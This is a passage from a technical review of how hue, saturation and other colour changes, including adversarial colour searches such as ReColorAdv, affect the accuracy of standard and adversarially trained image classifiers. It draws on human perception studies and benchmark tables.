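Many networks set negative results to zero before passing them on. A red-minus-green unit that responded strongly to the original outline would then pass on nothing after the rotation. A unit with the opposite weights would start to respond, but later layers may not have learned to treat the two signals alike. The boundaries can therefore stay in place while the units that respond to them change.

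The first row of the table also shows a problem with using HSV value to measure structure. Value, the largest of the RGB channels, stays at 200, so the object remains 62 steps above its background. But the object's luma rises from about 95 to 138, the same as the background's. The luma contrast therefore falls from 43 to zero, and by this measure the outline survives only in colour.

Luma is an approximation, because it weights the coded numbers in the file instead of the light that a screen emits. On the CIELAB lightness scale, the red is about 45, the green 71 and the grey 57, so the rotation turns an object darker than its background into a lighter one. A grey of about 174 would match the green in lightness. Against that background, the red object would be 26 units darker, and the rotation would remove the difference. The background that hides the object therefore depends on the brightness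 scale.

Burgert and colleagues make a similar assumption when they describe shuffling the colour channels as leaving intensity unaltered. A 120° hue rotation is one such shuffle. It keeps the plain average of the three channels the same, at 100 for both the red and the green, but changes the perceived brightness.

Rotation can also add contrast. Against a grey of 95, the red object has no luma contrast before rotation and a contrast of 43 after it. With two coloured regions, the order of brightness may flip. A red shape (luma 95) on a blue ground of (50, 50, 200) (luma 67) becomes, after a 240° rotation, a blue shape (67) on a green ground (138). Shading within a single hue is less affected. If the shadowed side of the red object is (100, 25, 25), its luma is half that of the lit side before and after any rotation.

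### Saturation shifts that merge colours

Saturation shifts can do more damage because they can turn different colours into the same one. Removing all saturation while keeping the HSV value turns both (200, 50, 50) and (50, 200, 50) into (200, 200, 200), so a red apple in the first colour would lose its outline against leaves in the second. Pure blue and white also share a value, 255, so blue lettering on a white sign would vanish.

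Ordinary greyscale conversion, based on luma, would keep the apple visible because the red becomes 95 and the green 138. But it would merge the green with a grey of 138. Any conversion to greyscale must merge some colours, since it maps more than 16 million of them to 256 shades. "Removing the colour" can therefore mean any of several operations, which delete different boundaries.

Raising saturation can merge colours too, because saturation cannot exceed 1. The red (200, 50, 50) has a saturation of 0.75 and the pink (200, 100, 100) has 0.5. Adding 0.5 brings both to 1, so both colours become (200, 0, 0) and a red stripe on a pink shirt disappears.

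Smaller shifts weaken boundaries but don't remove them. Lowering saturation by 0.5 turns the apple and leaves into (200, 150, 150) and (150, 200, 150), which reduces their difference in luma from 43 to 14.

In photographs, neighbouring objects seldom have exactly the same HSV value, and any boundary in the value channel survives every colour shift. Hosseini and Poovendran also look for the smallest saturation shift that fools the classifier. They do this because extreme shifts look unnatural, but it also limits the loss of boundaries. The extreme cases are still a reason to check the images before counting every misclassification as an error about an intact shape.

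### Recolouring at fixed lightness

A colour space that separates lightness from colour avoids much of the brightness problem. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, recolour images in Lab by changing only the a\* and b\* channels:

$$(L^*, a^*, b^*) \rightarrow (L^*, a^* + \delta_a, b^* + \delta_b)$$

Every boundary between lighter and darker regions then keeps its contrast, at least until the computer converts the image back to red, green and blue. A screen can't show some Lab colours. For example, the red pixel (200, 50, 50) has Lab coordinates of about (45, 58, 37). Its opposite at the same lightness, (45, −58, −37), would need a negative amount of red light. Setting red to zero gives a teal of about (0, 132, 167), whose lightness is 51 instead of 45. ColorFool's final step also forces pixel values into the valid range, so it may change the lightness of strong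 colours and make some different colours identical.

This problem can be small in ordinary photographs, because most contain few such strong colours. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) inverted the colours of ImageNet photographs while keeping luminance fixed. Only 0.34% of pixel values fell outside the valid range, by an average of about one step out of 255.

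Unlike a colour map, ColorFool also applies different rules to different parts of an image. A segmentation network first finds people, sky, vegetation and water. The attack leaves people unchanged, shifts the colours of sky, vegetation and water separately within ranges that look natural, and applies another shift to everything else, so two pixels that start the same colour can end up different colours. For example, if a hazy sea and sky are the same colour, the attack could create a visible horizon between them. Keeping lightness fixed preserves brightness boundaries, but only a single one-to-one colour map also preserves all the colour boundaries.

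### What people recognise without the usual colours

Hosseini and Poovendran support their rule by citing the human shape bias, which Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones reported in a 1988 study of children. A child saw an unfamiliar object, heard that it was a "dax", and then judged which other objects were also daxes. According to a textbook figure from Macmillan, children mostly chose objects of the same shape, even when size or surface texture differed. The experiment tested how children extend a new word to other objects, not whether anyone can recognise a familiar object in the wrong colour. When an experimenter asks only for something that "goes with" the first object, young children do not show this preference for shape.

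Recognition tests offer better evidence. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, three people saw photographs for a fifth of a second each, followed by a patch of noise, and chose among 16 categories such as dog, car and chair. Half the photographs were in colour and half in greyscale. The three people were 0.47, 1.25 and 3.91 percentage points less accurate on the greyscale photographs. None of these losses was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though a small effect could easily go undetected with 640 trials per condition. Three standard networks lost between 2.90 and 7.72 points, and two of them lost less than the most affected person did.

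Burgert and colleagues found an even smaller effect in 20 people, using the same exposure time and 16 categories. People classified 96.9% of the original photographs correctly and kept 99.9% of that accuracy in greyscale. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the originals correctly and kept 92.4% of that accuracy in greyscale. When the researchers cut the photographs into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the layout of boundaries but leaves the colours, people kept only 76.3% of their original accuracy. The photographs were mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence, so they were easier than a random sample.

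Greyscale removes colour cues without adding misleading ones. To test false colours, Geirhos and colleagues showed six people photographs with every hue replaced by its opposite. They kept luminance the same by measuring the light from their monitor and using a colour space based on the eye's receptors. Each person completed 1,120 trials, half of them with normal colours. People and three standard networks reached similar accuracy on the false-colour images, as they did on greyscale, and the researchers class both changes as comparatively minor. People outperformed the networks under every other kind of distortion in the experiments, including noise and blur.

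These results support recolouring at fixed luminance, which changes an image less than an HSV hue rotation does. The categories were also broad, and many of the objects in them, such as cars, chairs and bottles, come in almost any colour.

### Objects with a characteristic colour

Tanaka and Presnell (1999), in *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*, asked whether colour matters more for objects that people associate with one colour. They first had 30 students list three visible features of each of 48 objects and then name its typical colour. An object counted as having a characteristic colour if people tended to list that colour first. Lemons qualified because 90% of the students listed yellow first. Everyone named brown as the typical colour of tables, but nobody listed it first, so tables did not qualify.

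In the most relevant of their experiments, another 30 students read an object's name and then decided whether a picture matched it. Each object appeared in its usual colour, in greyscale and in a wrong colour, such as a blue banana. The average times for correct answers, in milliseconds, were:

| Objects | Usual colour | Greyscale | Wrong colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a characteristic colour | 612 | 667 | 718 |
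| Without one | 630 | 635 | 662 |

A wrong colour slowed recognition by 106 milliseconds for objects with a characteristic colour. The differences for other objects were not statistically reliable. People could look for as long as they liked, and they rarely made errors. Across all objects, the error rate was 2% with the usual colour, 3% in greyscale and 5% with the wrong colour.

The effect of colour varied widely between objects. Students took 556 milliseconds to verify a fire engine in its usual red and 775 in a wrong colour, but were faster with a miscoloured stop sign (591) than with a red one (639). When Tanaka and Presnell treated objects instead of people as the random sample, the difference between the two groups of objects narrowly missed significance. It reached significance only after they removed four objects to match the groups more closely in greyscale.

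Other studies mostly agree that colour has a modest effect. *The role of color in object recognition*, a meta-analysis of 35 experiments with 1,535 participants, found an average effect of 0.28 standard deviations. The effect was 0.43 for objects with a characteristic colour and 0.18 for other objects. *The role of color diagnosticity in object recognition and representation* found that the right colour speeds up naming and a wrong one slows it down. In *Color improves object recognition in normal and low vision* (Wurm, Legge and colleagues, 1993), people also named foods faster in colour, but the gain did not depend on how characteristic the colour was. Tanaka and Presnell reply that most foods have a characteristic colour, which leaves too narrow a range to reveal a difference.

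Colour might matter more in the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, where outlines are coarse. When Tanaka and Presnell blurred their pictures, average response times rose from 753 to 932 milliseconds, and the blur affected objects with a characteristic colour less than the others. But Wurm and colleagues found that colour helped people with normal sight about as much in sharp pictures as in blurred ones. Neither experiment combined blur with wrong colours, which would be closer to a colour-shifted CIFAR-10 image.

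## How much accuracy robust classifiers lose on recoloured images

In most of the larger tests, robust classifiers lose more accuracy on recoloured images than standard ones do, though in a few small tests standard classifiers lose more. The size of the difference depends on the colour change and the training method.

The colour changes in these tests, such as a 36° hue rotation or a conversion to greyscale, were chosen in advance. Searching for the most harmful colour change for each image can only lower accuracy further, so these results describe average damage and not the worst case.

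### Hue rotation and greyscale on ImageNet

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) provide the most detailed figures in *The Shape of Events*. They trained nine versions of ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, and tested them on the ImageNet validation images. They mainly studied event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures, and included the robust network for comparison.

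The classifier was trained with PGD under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using ten steps of 2/255. For the colour test, the hue of every validation image was rotated by each multiple of 36° from 0° to 324°, and accuracy was averaged over the ten angles. In a separate test, the images were converted to greyscale.

The first of the ten angles, 0°, leaves the image unchanged, so including it slightly understates the average loss. Without it, the standard network's average accuracy is (10 × 61.8 − 73.9) / 9, or about 60.5%. The third row of the table uses this correction. Accuracies are percentages, and losses are percentage points below the same network's clean accuracy.

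| Images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9 | 66.0 | – | – |
| Hue, all ten angles | 61.8 | 50.6 | 12.1 | 15.4 |
| Hue, without 0° | 60.5 | 48.9 | 13.4 | 17.1 |
| Greyscale | 62.45 | 49.50 | 11.5 | 16.5 |

The robust network lost the most accuracy under hue rotation of all nine networks. With 50,000 test images, the chance selection of images would shift the figures by only a few tenths of a percentage point. However, Kihara and colleagues used a single random seed for training, so the figures do not measure variation between training runs.

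The average also hides differences between angles. The standard network's accuracy fell sharply at some rotations and much less at others.

Robust networks can lose less accuracy than standard ones under other large changes. When Kihara and colleagues added strong, very fine-grained random noise, the standard network lost 29.6 points and the robust one lost 1.5. Adversarial training therefore protected this network against some changes that were not in its training, but not against recolouring.

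### Separating the colour effect from lower clean accuracy

Kihara and colleagues mostly compare the two networks on the same recoloured images, where the robust network is 11.2 points less accurate on hue rotation and about 13 points less accurate on greyscale. It was already 7.9 points less accurate on the original images, which accounts for about two-thirds of the difference under true hue rotations and about 60% of the difference on greyscale. Recolouring adds the remaining 3.7 and 5.1 points, respectively.

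Percentage points may understate the effect, because the robust network started with fewer correct answers. Under the nine true rotations, its number of correct answers fell by 26%, compared with 18% for the standard network. On greyscale images, the falls were 25% and 15%.

The networks look more alike when compared by the relative increase in errors instead of the fall in correct answers. Hue rotation raised the number of errors by about half for both, so by this measure it affects them about equally. Greyscale raised it by 44% for the standard network and 49% for the robust one. The fall in correct answers is the more useful measure because the question is how often recolouring turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

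A better test would use only images that both networks label correctly before the change, as Chen and colleagues did in their distortion tests. The robust network may correctly label a different and perhaps easier set of images, and overall averages cannot show whether recognising those images depends more on colour.

Low clean accuracy alone does not make a network fragile to colour changes. Another ResNet-34 in the study had a clean accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below the robust network's, but lost only 8.6 points on greyscale images. However, it had learned partly from a network trained on black-and-white images, which probably made it depend less on colour.

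Some of the errors may be reasonable, since colour helps define certain ImageNet classes, such as the indigo bunting. This makes each network's drop in accuracy harder to interpret, but it affects the comparison between them less, because both were tested on the same images with the same labels.

### Differences in how the two networks were trained

The two networks differed in more than adversarial training. Kihara and colleagues trained the standard network for 120 epochs (passes through the training set) and the robust one for 50. They also altered the standard network's training images in two ways. RandAugment applied two randomly chosen alterations to each image, from a list that includes changes in colour and contrast, and random erasing blanked out a rectangle in some images. They used neither method on the robust network, to avoid interfering with the PGD perturbations.

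RandAugment matters most here because it alters the colours of training images, and a network trained on altered colours should lose less accuracy when tested on them. Only the standard network was trained with RandAugment, which may explain some of the extra 3.7 and 5.1 points that the robust network lost.

Kihara and colleagues also trained a network on images with added random noise, using the same learning rate and most of the same optimiser settings as for the robust network. Unlike the robust network, it had RandAugment's image alterations and the full 120 epochs. It lost 11.0 points on greyscale and 11.8 on the ten-angle hue average, close to the standard network's 11.5 and 12.1. The optimiser settings alone therefore do not explain the robust network's larger loss. The shorter training, the missing image alterations and adversarial training itself all remain possible causes.

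The study also gives a rough idea of how much a training recipe can matter. When the researchers retrained the standard network for 300 epochs with several further improvements, its accuracy loss under the nine true rotations fell by about 1.5 points, from 13.4 to 12.0. The robust network's extra loss was 3.7 points, more than twice as large. But both standard recipes included RandAugment, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of removing it. The study did not include a standard network trained for 50 epochs without RandAugment or random erasing, which would have tested this more directly.

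There is also some doubt about how robust the robust network was. Kihara and colleagues attacked their networks only with budgets up to 1/255, and wrote that "all models collapse" beyond that. A network successfully trained at 8/255 should not collapse just above 1/255, so either the remark was not meant to cover the robust network, or that network's training gave less protection than expected. The network's clean accuracy of 66.0% also looks high for a small network trained at 8/255. The larger robust ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues tested was about eight points less accurate, although it was trained with a different norm. At budgets up to 1/255, the robust network still withstood attacks much better than the standard one.

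### Reversing the colours

An older experiment found what its researchers described as similar losses in both kinds of network. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, reversed every pixel value around the ImageNet average for its channel. If m is that average, the new value is

$$x' = 2m - x$$

The averages are about 124 for red, 116 for green and 104 for blue on the 0-to-255 scale. A red pixel with values (200, 50, 50) becomes roughly (47, 183, 157), a blue-green, and white becomes nearly black.

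| Network | Original accuracy | Reversed accuracy | Loss in points | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 75.84 | 32.36 | 43.5 | 43% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 71.52 | 23.26 | 48.3 | 33% |
| Robust AlexNet | 50.59 | 7.97 | 42.6 | 16% |

AlexNet is an older and smaller convolutional network. The standard version scored 13.18% on reversed images. The paper gives its original accuracy as 58.28% in one place and 55.28% in another, so the loss was either 45.1 or 42.1 points. The standard version kept 23% or 24% of its accuracy, compared with 16% for the robust version.

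Itazuri and colleagues concluded that robust and non-robust networks lost about the same amount of accuracy. This fits AlexNet's losses in percentage points, but the robust ResNet-50 lost 4.8 points more than the non-robust version, and repeated training runs varied by less than one point. In both designs, the robust network kept a smaller share of its original accuracy.

The reversal also swaps light and dark, so the result is weaker evidence about colour than it seems. The reversed images resemble photographic negatives, which even people find harder to recognise. This probably explains much of why accuracy falls by more than 40 points here but by 13 to 17 points under hue rotation. A network that depended heavily on patterns of light and shade would do badly on these images even if it ignored hue.

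Itazuri and colleagues used fairly mild adversarial training for the robust networks in this experiment: a one-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005 (about 1.3/255), less than a third of the usual ImageNet budget. This may be why the robust ResNet-50 lost only 4.3 points of clean accuracy. The extra loss on reversed images appeared despite the mild training.

### Coloured frames

Carletti and colleagues added coloured frames to images without changing the images' own colours. The frames were red, green, blue or white, and ranged from 1 to 4 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and from 1 to 20 pixels wide on ImageNet. A person can usually ignore a thin frame, because the main object is rarely at the edge.

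A 5-pixel frame covers less than 9% of an ImageNet image, but on average over the four colours, it lowered accuracy more than twice as much for robust networks as for standard ones. The drop in accuracy also varied more with frame colour for robust networks. The ImageNet experiments covered several ResNets, including wider versions, and VGG16, an older convolutional design.

These frames change an image by far more than the usual norm bounds allow. A frame that replaces a 5-pixel-wide border of a 224 × 224 image covers 4,380 pixels. Turning that many mid-grey pixels white changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 57, or 19 times a budget of 3.

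Carletti and colleagues present the result as evidence of a "color bias", meaning that robust networks depend on summary features of an image, such as its overall colour. A pure red 5-pixel frame around a mid-grey picture raises the average red value by about 11 steps out of 255 and lowers the average green and blue values by about as much, so it would affect a classifier that relied on average colour.

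But unlike a hue rotation, a frame also changes the shapes in the image. It adds four long, straight boundaries and can hide the edge of the picture, which sometimes contains part of the object or a useful background.

Another test in the same paper makes this alternative more plausible. Carletti and colleagues arranged four full-size copies of an image in a grid without changing any colours, and robust networks again lost more accuracy than standard ones. The researchers suggest that robust networks may depend more on finding the object near the centre. Whatever the cause, robust networks can be unusually sensitive to changes in layout, and adding a frame also changes the layout.

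The variation between frame colours is better evidence for a colour effect. Frames of equal width hide the same pixels and add boundaries in the same places, so any difference in results between red and blue frames must come from their colour or brightness. But if frames do twice as much damage to robust networks for any reason, the differences between colours could also double. Dividing the variation by the average loss would help to check this, as would painting the frame in each image's own average colour, which would hide the same pixels but barely change that average.

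The frame test shows that robust networks can fail under a harmless-looking change. Because it mixes colour change with occlusion, it cannot be used to determine how much of the failure is due to colour.

### Traffic signs without colour

Some smaller experiments give less consistent results. In the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) used CURE-TSR, a collection of cropped traffic-sign images. Each kind of disturbance in the collection ranges from level 0 (none) to level 5 (severe). One disturbance, decolourisation, removes colour from a sign but leaves its outline and symbol.

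Robey trained small convolutional networks on levels 0 and 1 and tested them on levels 2 to 5. The standard and robust networks had accuracies within half a percentage point of each other up to level 4. At level 5, the robust network reached 74.3% and the standard network 69.5%.

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), an earlier paper that became a chapter of the thesis, reports the opposite. After training on levels 0 and 2, its standard network scored 78.8% at level 5 and its robust network scored 64.9%. The table shows this test and three others that appear in both works. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs. The second column of each pair shows the robust network's results.

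| Test | Thesis: standard | Thesis: robust | 2020 paper: standard | 2020 paper: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decolourised signs, level 3 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 87.9 | 84.7 |
| Decolourised signs, level 4 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 85.1 | 75.2 |
| Decolourised signs, level 5 | 69.5 | 74.3 | 78.8 | 64.9 |
| SVHN, from low to high contrast | 35.2 | 32.9 | 55.9 | 57.9 |
| GTSRB, from low to high contrast | 67.0 | 69.5 | 44.5 | 41.9 |
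| GTSRB, from dark to bright | 65.0 | 67.6 | 40.3 | 34.7 |

In every test, the network that scores higher in the paper scores lower in the thesis, at least at the highest level of decolourisation. Training on level 2 instead of level 1 might explain part of the difference for decolourised signs, since the networks saw stronger examples of the change. But such examples should help both networks, and the robust one scored 9.4 points lower at level 5 in the paper than in the thesis. Because the results reverse, neither work is a sound basis for saying which type of network classifies decolourised signs more accurately.

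The thesis's results also raise doubts about how robust its networks were. Robey trained them with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. Adversarial training at that budget should normally lower accuracy on colour photographs a lot, but the robust network scored 88.1% on mildly decolourised signs, almost the same as the standard network's 88.4%.

On SVHN, networks trained on colour photographs of house numbers scored 74.5% on greyscale ones, with or without adversarial training. Colour doesn't help identify the digit in a house number, so learning it would have done little to improve either network's accuracy in training.

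### Changing the background colour

Robust networks more consistently did worse when the colour changed behind a digit or other simple object. Robey coloured the plain backgrounds of images in MNIST and five similar collections, which include handwritten letters, Japanese characters and clothing. In six tests, the networks trained on images with blue backgrounds and then classified images with red ones. In a seventh, they trained on greyscale MNIST digits and then classified digits on backgrounds of many colours.

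The robust network scored lower in all seven tests, by between 0.2 and 14.2 points. The largest gap was on handwritten letters, where the standard network scored 63.5% and the robust one 49.3%. With backgrounds of many colours, the standard network scored 87.8% and the robust one 75.9%. Both networks got worse on that test as training continued, which suggests they were increasingly fitting the background they had seen.

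The colour changes in these tests clearly preserve content, because the objects keep their shape and position and the right label never depends on the background. However, the tests are an unusual kind of recolouring. In the blue-to-red tests, the networks saw only one background colour in training, so they could not learn that it could vary. The results also omit accuracy on the original background, so part of each gap may have existed before the colour changed. This matters less for MNIST digits, which both kinds of network usually label almost perfectly.

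### Brightness, contrast and fog

Changes in brightness and contrast resemble recolouring, but they alter light and dark instead of hue. The evidence on them is mixed. Besides the reversals in the table above, Robey found that the standard network was more accurate than the robust one on CURE-TSR signs that were darkened (47.6% against 43.6%) or overexposed (66.0% against 64.7%). But when networks were trained on SVHN images of medium brightness and tested on images of every brightness, the robust one was 0.9 points more accurate.

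Kihara and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Dong Yin and colleagues, which found that adversarial training improves accuracy on noisy and blurred images but markedly lowers it under changes such as fog. Fog is more like a colour change than random noise is, in that it lays a smooth, pale layer over a large area, whereas noise changes neighbouring pixels independently.

Fog changes more than colour. It varies across an image and reduces the contrast of outlines, so a drop in accuracy on foggy images could come from weaker boundaries, even in a network that makes little use of colour.

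In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, a little training on haze reversed the ranking of the standard and adversarially trained networks. When trained only on clear traffic signs, the standard network scored 57.2% on hazy signs and the adversarially trained one scored 50.9%. When training also included signs with mild haze, the adversarially trained network scored higher at all three of the more severe levels, with 83.8% against 55.2% at level 3. If colour behaves similarly, the missing RandAugment in the ImageNet experiment could be an important difference. But the haze result also looks fragile, because in the thesis the two networks were within two points of each other at every level after training on clear signs and the mildest haze.

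### Transformers and image-text models

All the robust networks in these five works are convolutional, so none of the works tests an adversarially trained vision transformer on recoloured images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how strongly each patch should influence the others. Carletti et al. and Kihara et al. both name transformers as a subject for future research.

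The same gap exists for image-text models such as CLIP. Wang and colleagues showed that adversarial training can make a CLIP-style model withstand norm-bounded attacks on ImageNet, but we can't tell from that result how the model would classify a green fire engine. Training on a very large collection of photographs might reduce the model's dependence on colour, because the collection shows many objects in unusual colours. But captions often mention colour, so keeping track of it helps the model match images with captions.

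The losses measured on ResNets are therefore weak evidence about these newer models. Where model weights are public, the newer models could be tested without new training. Repeating the ten-angle hue test on the full ImageNet validation set takes 500,000 classifications per model, and each result could be compared with that of a standard model of the same design and training data.

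## Searching for the colour change that fools a classifier

The previous tests applied the same few recolourings to every image. An attacker can instead try many recolourings of a single image and keep one that the classifier gets wrong. Such searches lower accuracy much further, to below 10% in some tests.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

Let T be a family of colour changes, such as all hue rotations. Average accuracy is the chance of a correct label after a random change from T. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly after every change in T:

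$$A_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\mathbf{1}\{F(t(x)) = y\}\big] \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\{F(t(x)) = y\}\Big]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

A classifier's average accuracy across hue angles is a poor guide to its accuracy against a search for the angle that fools it. Suppose two classifiers each label ten images at ten hue angles. One mislabels each image at just one angle, and the other mislabels a single image at all ten. Both have an average accuracy of 90%, but their worst-case accuracies are 0% and 90% respectively.

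Most families contain too many changes to try them all, so accuracy after a search is again only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

### Random search over hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran used a simple search for their colour-shifted images:

1. Convert the image to HSV.
2. On trial i, counting from 0, draw a hue shift at random from the whole colour circle and a saturation shift at random between −i/1000 and i/1000.
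3. Apply both shifts to every pixel, leave the value channel alone, and classify the result.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise start the next trial, up to a maximum of 1,000.

The attacker needs only the classifier's label, not its weights or gradients. The first trial changes only the hue, and later trials allow gradually larger shifts in saturation, so the search favours mild changes. A search that runs to the end tries about 330 saturation shifts of 0.1 or less and only about five above 0.9.

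The search has only two numbers to choose, so 1,000 trials cover the possibilities fairly well. If 0.3% of draws would fool the classifier, the search has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the search | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% | 6% |
| Robust network from Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 8.4% | 10% |

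A single random hue shift fooled VGG16 on more than 14% of images. The network's average accuracy under hue rotation was therefore roughly 80%, compared with 5.7% after the full search.

Images differed widely in how well they withstood the search. If every image had a 14% chance of being misclassified in each trial, only about 5% would still be classified correctly after 20 trials, and practically none after 1,000. The images that VGG16 still labelled correctly at the end must have been unusually resistant.

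The attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label. This succeeded in 35.4% of attempts on images that VGG16 had labelled correctly, so colour shifts could move an image to about three of the nine wrong classes on average.

Adversarial training barely helped against this search, whereas in the tests of average accuracy on ImageNet, robust networks usually lost more than standard ones. The comparison between the two networks here is weak because their designs differ, and because a search that pushes both accuracies close to zero can hide a real difference. The number of trials needed to fool each network would reveal more, but the paper gives this only for VGG16.

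Shamsabadi and colleagues ran their own version of the search on CIFAR-10 and got a less favourable result for adversarial training. Their search changed the label of 86.7% of images for a standard ResNet-110, 89.6% for a network trained with an extra loss that keeps the classes apart internally, and 96.6% for a network trained with both that loss and adversarial training. However, a norm-bounded attack still fooled this last network on half the images, so adversarial training only partly protected it even against the changes it targeted.

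Results on ImageNet vary even more. In the same paper, the search fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 88.9% of 3,000 images. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran the 1,000-trial search against a robust ResNet-50, trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and fooled it on only 14.2% of 2,966 images. But the robust network had labelled all of these images correctly before the search, and most were among the five in each class on which it was most confident. Images chosen this way are hard to push into an error, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show how much protection adversarial training gave.

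Hosseini and Poovendran judged by inspection that the objects remained recognisable. This is plausible for most shifts, but raising saturation can turn almost identical greys into different colours. The greys (101, 100, 100) and (100, 101, 100) look the same, but in HSV the first has a red hue and the second a green one. Adding 0.3 to their saturation turns them into about (101, 70, 70) and (70, 101, 70), which are plainly red and green. A grey area with slight camera noise could therefore develop coloured speckles. Human labels for the images found late in the search would help to show how often such damage matters.

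### One function for all colours

ReColorAdv, Laidlaw and Feizi's functional attack, allows far more varied colour changes than two shifts do, but limits their size. The attacker looks for one function f that makes the classifier fail when it turns every colour c into f(c).

To describe f with a finite list of numbers, the attack places a grid of points in the colour space and stores a new colour for each point. Most pixel colours fall between grid points, inside a small cube with eight grid points at its corners. Trilinear interpolation averages the new colours of those corners, giving nearer corners more weight:

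$$f(c) = \sum_{j=1}^{8} w_j(c)\, f(g_j), \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{8} w_j(c) = 1$$

Suppose the attack moves two grid points along one axis, the first from 0.50 to 0.53 and the second from 0.60 to 0.61. A colour at 0.52 lies a fifth of the way from the first point's original position to the second's, so it moves to 0.8 × 0.53 + 0.2 × 0.61 = 0.546.

Each grid point can move only a limited distance along each colour axis. In RGB the limit is 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255. This is three times the usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10, but much less than the 150 steps by which a 120° hue rotation can change a strong red. The attack can lighten a red or make it slightly more orange, but it cannot turn a red car green.

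The bound alone would still let similar colours move in opposite directions, like the two greys above. The attack therefore adds a smoothness penalty, which compares the movement of each grid point with that of its neighbours N(j):

$$\min_f \; L_{\text{adv}}(f, x) + \lambda \sum_j \sum_{k \in N(j)} \left\| (f(g_j) - g_j) - (f(g_k) - g_k) \right\|_2$$

The first term falls as the correct class loses its lead over the others. The penalty's weight, λ, is 0.05. The attacker minimises the total with 300 gradient steps, which requires full access to the network.

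The penalty matters because the grid is fine. In CIELUV it has 16 × 32 × 32 points with three numbers each, 49,152 in total, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Without the penalty, an attacker could recolour many pixels almost independently whenever their colours fell in different parts of the grid, and the functional attack would start to resemble an ordinary pixelwise one.

Laidlaw and Feizi used CIELUV for their main results because distances in it match perceived colour differences better than distances in RGB do. In one example, the RGB version left bright green patches, while the CIELUV version looked more realistic. They made the grid coarser along the lightness axis because a fine grid sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and its dark parts purple.

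The CIELUV bound was 0.06 on axes rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which allows lightness to change by up to 6 units. The paper gives the limit for the two colour axes as 3 units, but its conversion formula implies 12, so the colour changes may have been larger than stated.

### The theorem on combined changes

Laidlaw and Feizi's theorem, that additive and functional changes together permit images that neither permits alone, concerns greyscale images with at least two pixels, whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. The functional model multiplies every pixel by one factor between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂. The additive model changes each pixel separately by up to ε₁, where ε₁ is smaller than ε₂. If at least one pixel of an image x is brighter than ε₁/ε₂, then

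$$t_{\text{add}}(x) \cup t_{\text{func}}(x) \subsetneq t_{\text{combined}}(x)$$

The proof constructs an image that only the combined model permits. Call the bright pixel x₂, darken everything by the full amount, and then add ε₁ to the first pixel only:

$$\tilde{x} = \big((1-\varepsilon_2)x_1 + \varepsilon_1,\; (1-\varepsilon_2)x_2,\; \ldots,\; (1-\varepsilon_2)x_n\big)$$

The additive model could not have produced this image, because the second pixel has moved by ε₂x₂, which is more than ε₁. The functional model could not have produced it either, because it would need a factor of 1 − ε₂ to match the second pixel, and that factor would leave the first pixel too dark by ε₁.

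The brightness condition is easy to meet. With ε₁ = 8/255 and ε₂ = 0.1, one pixel above 80 on the 0-to-255 scale is enough. The theorem covers only brightness changes. It defines which images an attacker may use, but doesn't show whether a classifier misclassifies them.

### Bounded colour changes against robust networks

Laidlaw and Feizi attacked eleven CIFAR-10 networks, eight of which had been trained on recolourings, sideways pixel shifts or greyscale images. The other three were a standard ResNet-32, a ResNet-32 trained adversarially at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network when its output for an altered image differs from its output for the original. The table gives the percentage accuracy of these three networks. "Additive" means an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255.

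| Attack | Standard | Adversarially trained | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Colour only, RGB | 5.9 | 74.9 | 81.3 |
| Colour only, CIELUV | 3.0 | 50.6 | 59.2 |
| Additive only | 0.0 | 30.6 | 53.6 |
| Colour (CIELUV) and additive | 0.0 | 8.9 | 22.0 |

Adversarial training helped a great deal against colour changes alone. Under the CIELUV attack, the two robust networks kept 60% and 70% of their clean accuracy, while the standard network kept 3%. Neither robust network had trained on recoloured images.

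These results probably differ from Hosseini and Poovendran's largely because ReColorAdv makes smaller colour changes. Its images stay fairly close to the norm ball used in training, and the protection from that training may extend somewhat beyond the ball. A large hue shift lands much further out. Neither paper tested this explanation by gradually increasing the colour bound on the same robust network, so it remains a guess. The two searches also differ in other ways, including their use of gradients.

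Adding colour changes to an additive attack lowered accuracy by another 22 points for the adversarially trained network and 32 points for TRADES. The theorem allows for such a result but does not guarantee it. These figures come from combining the two attacks, so they do not measure the effect of recolouring alone. The paper's lowest accuracy for TRADES, 5.7%, also includes a third attack that shifts pixels sideways.

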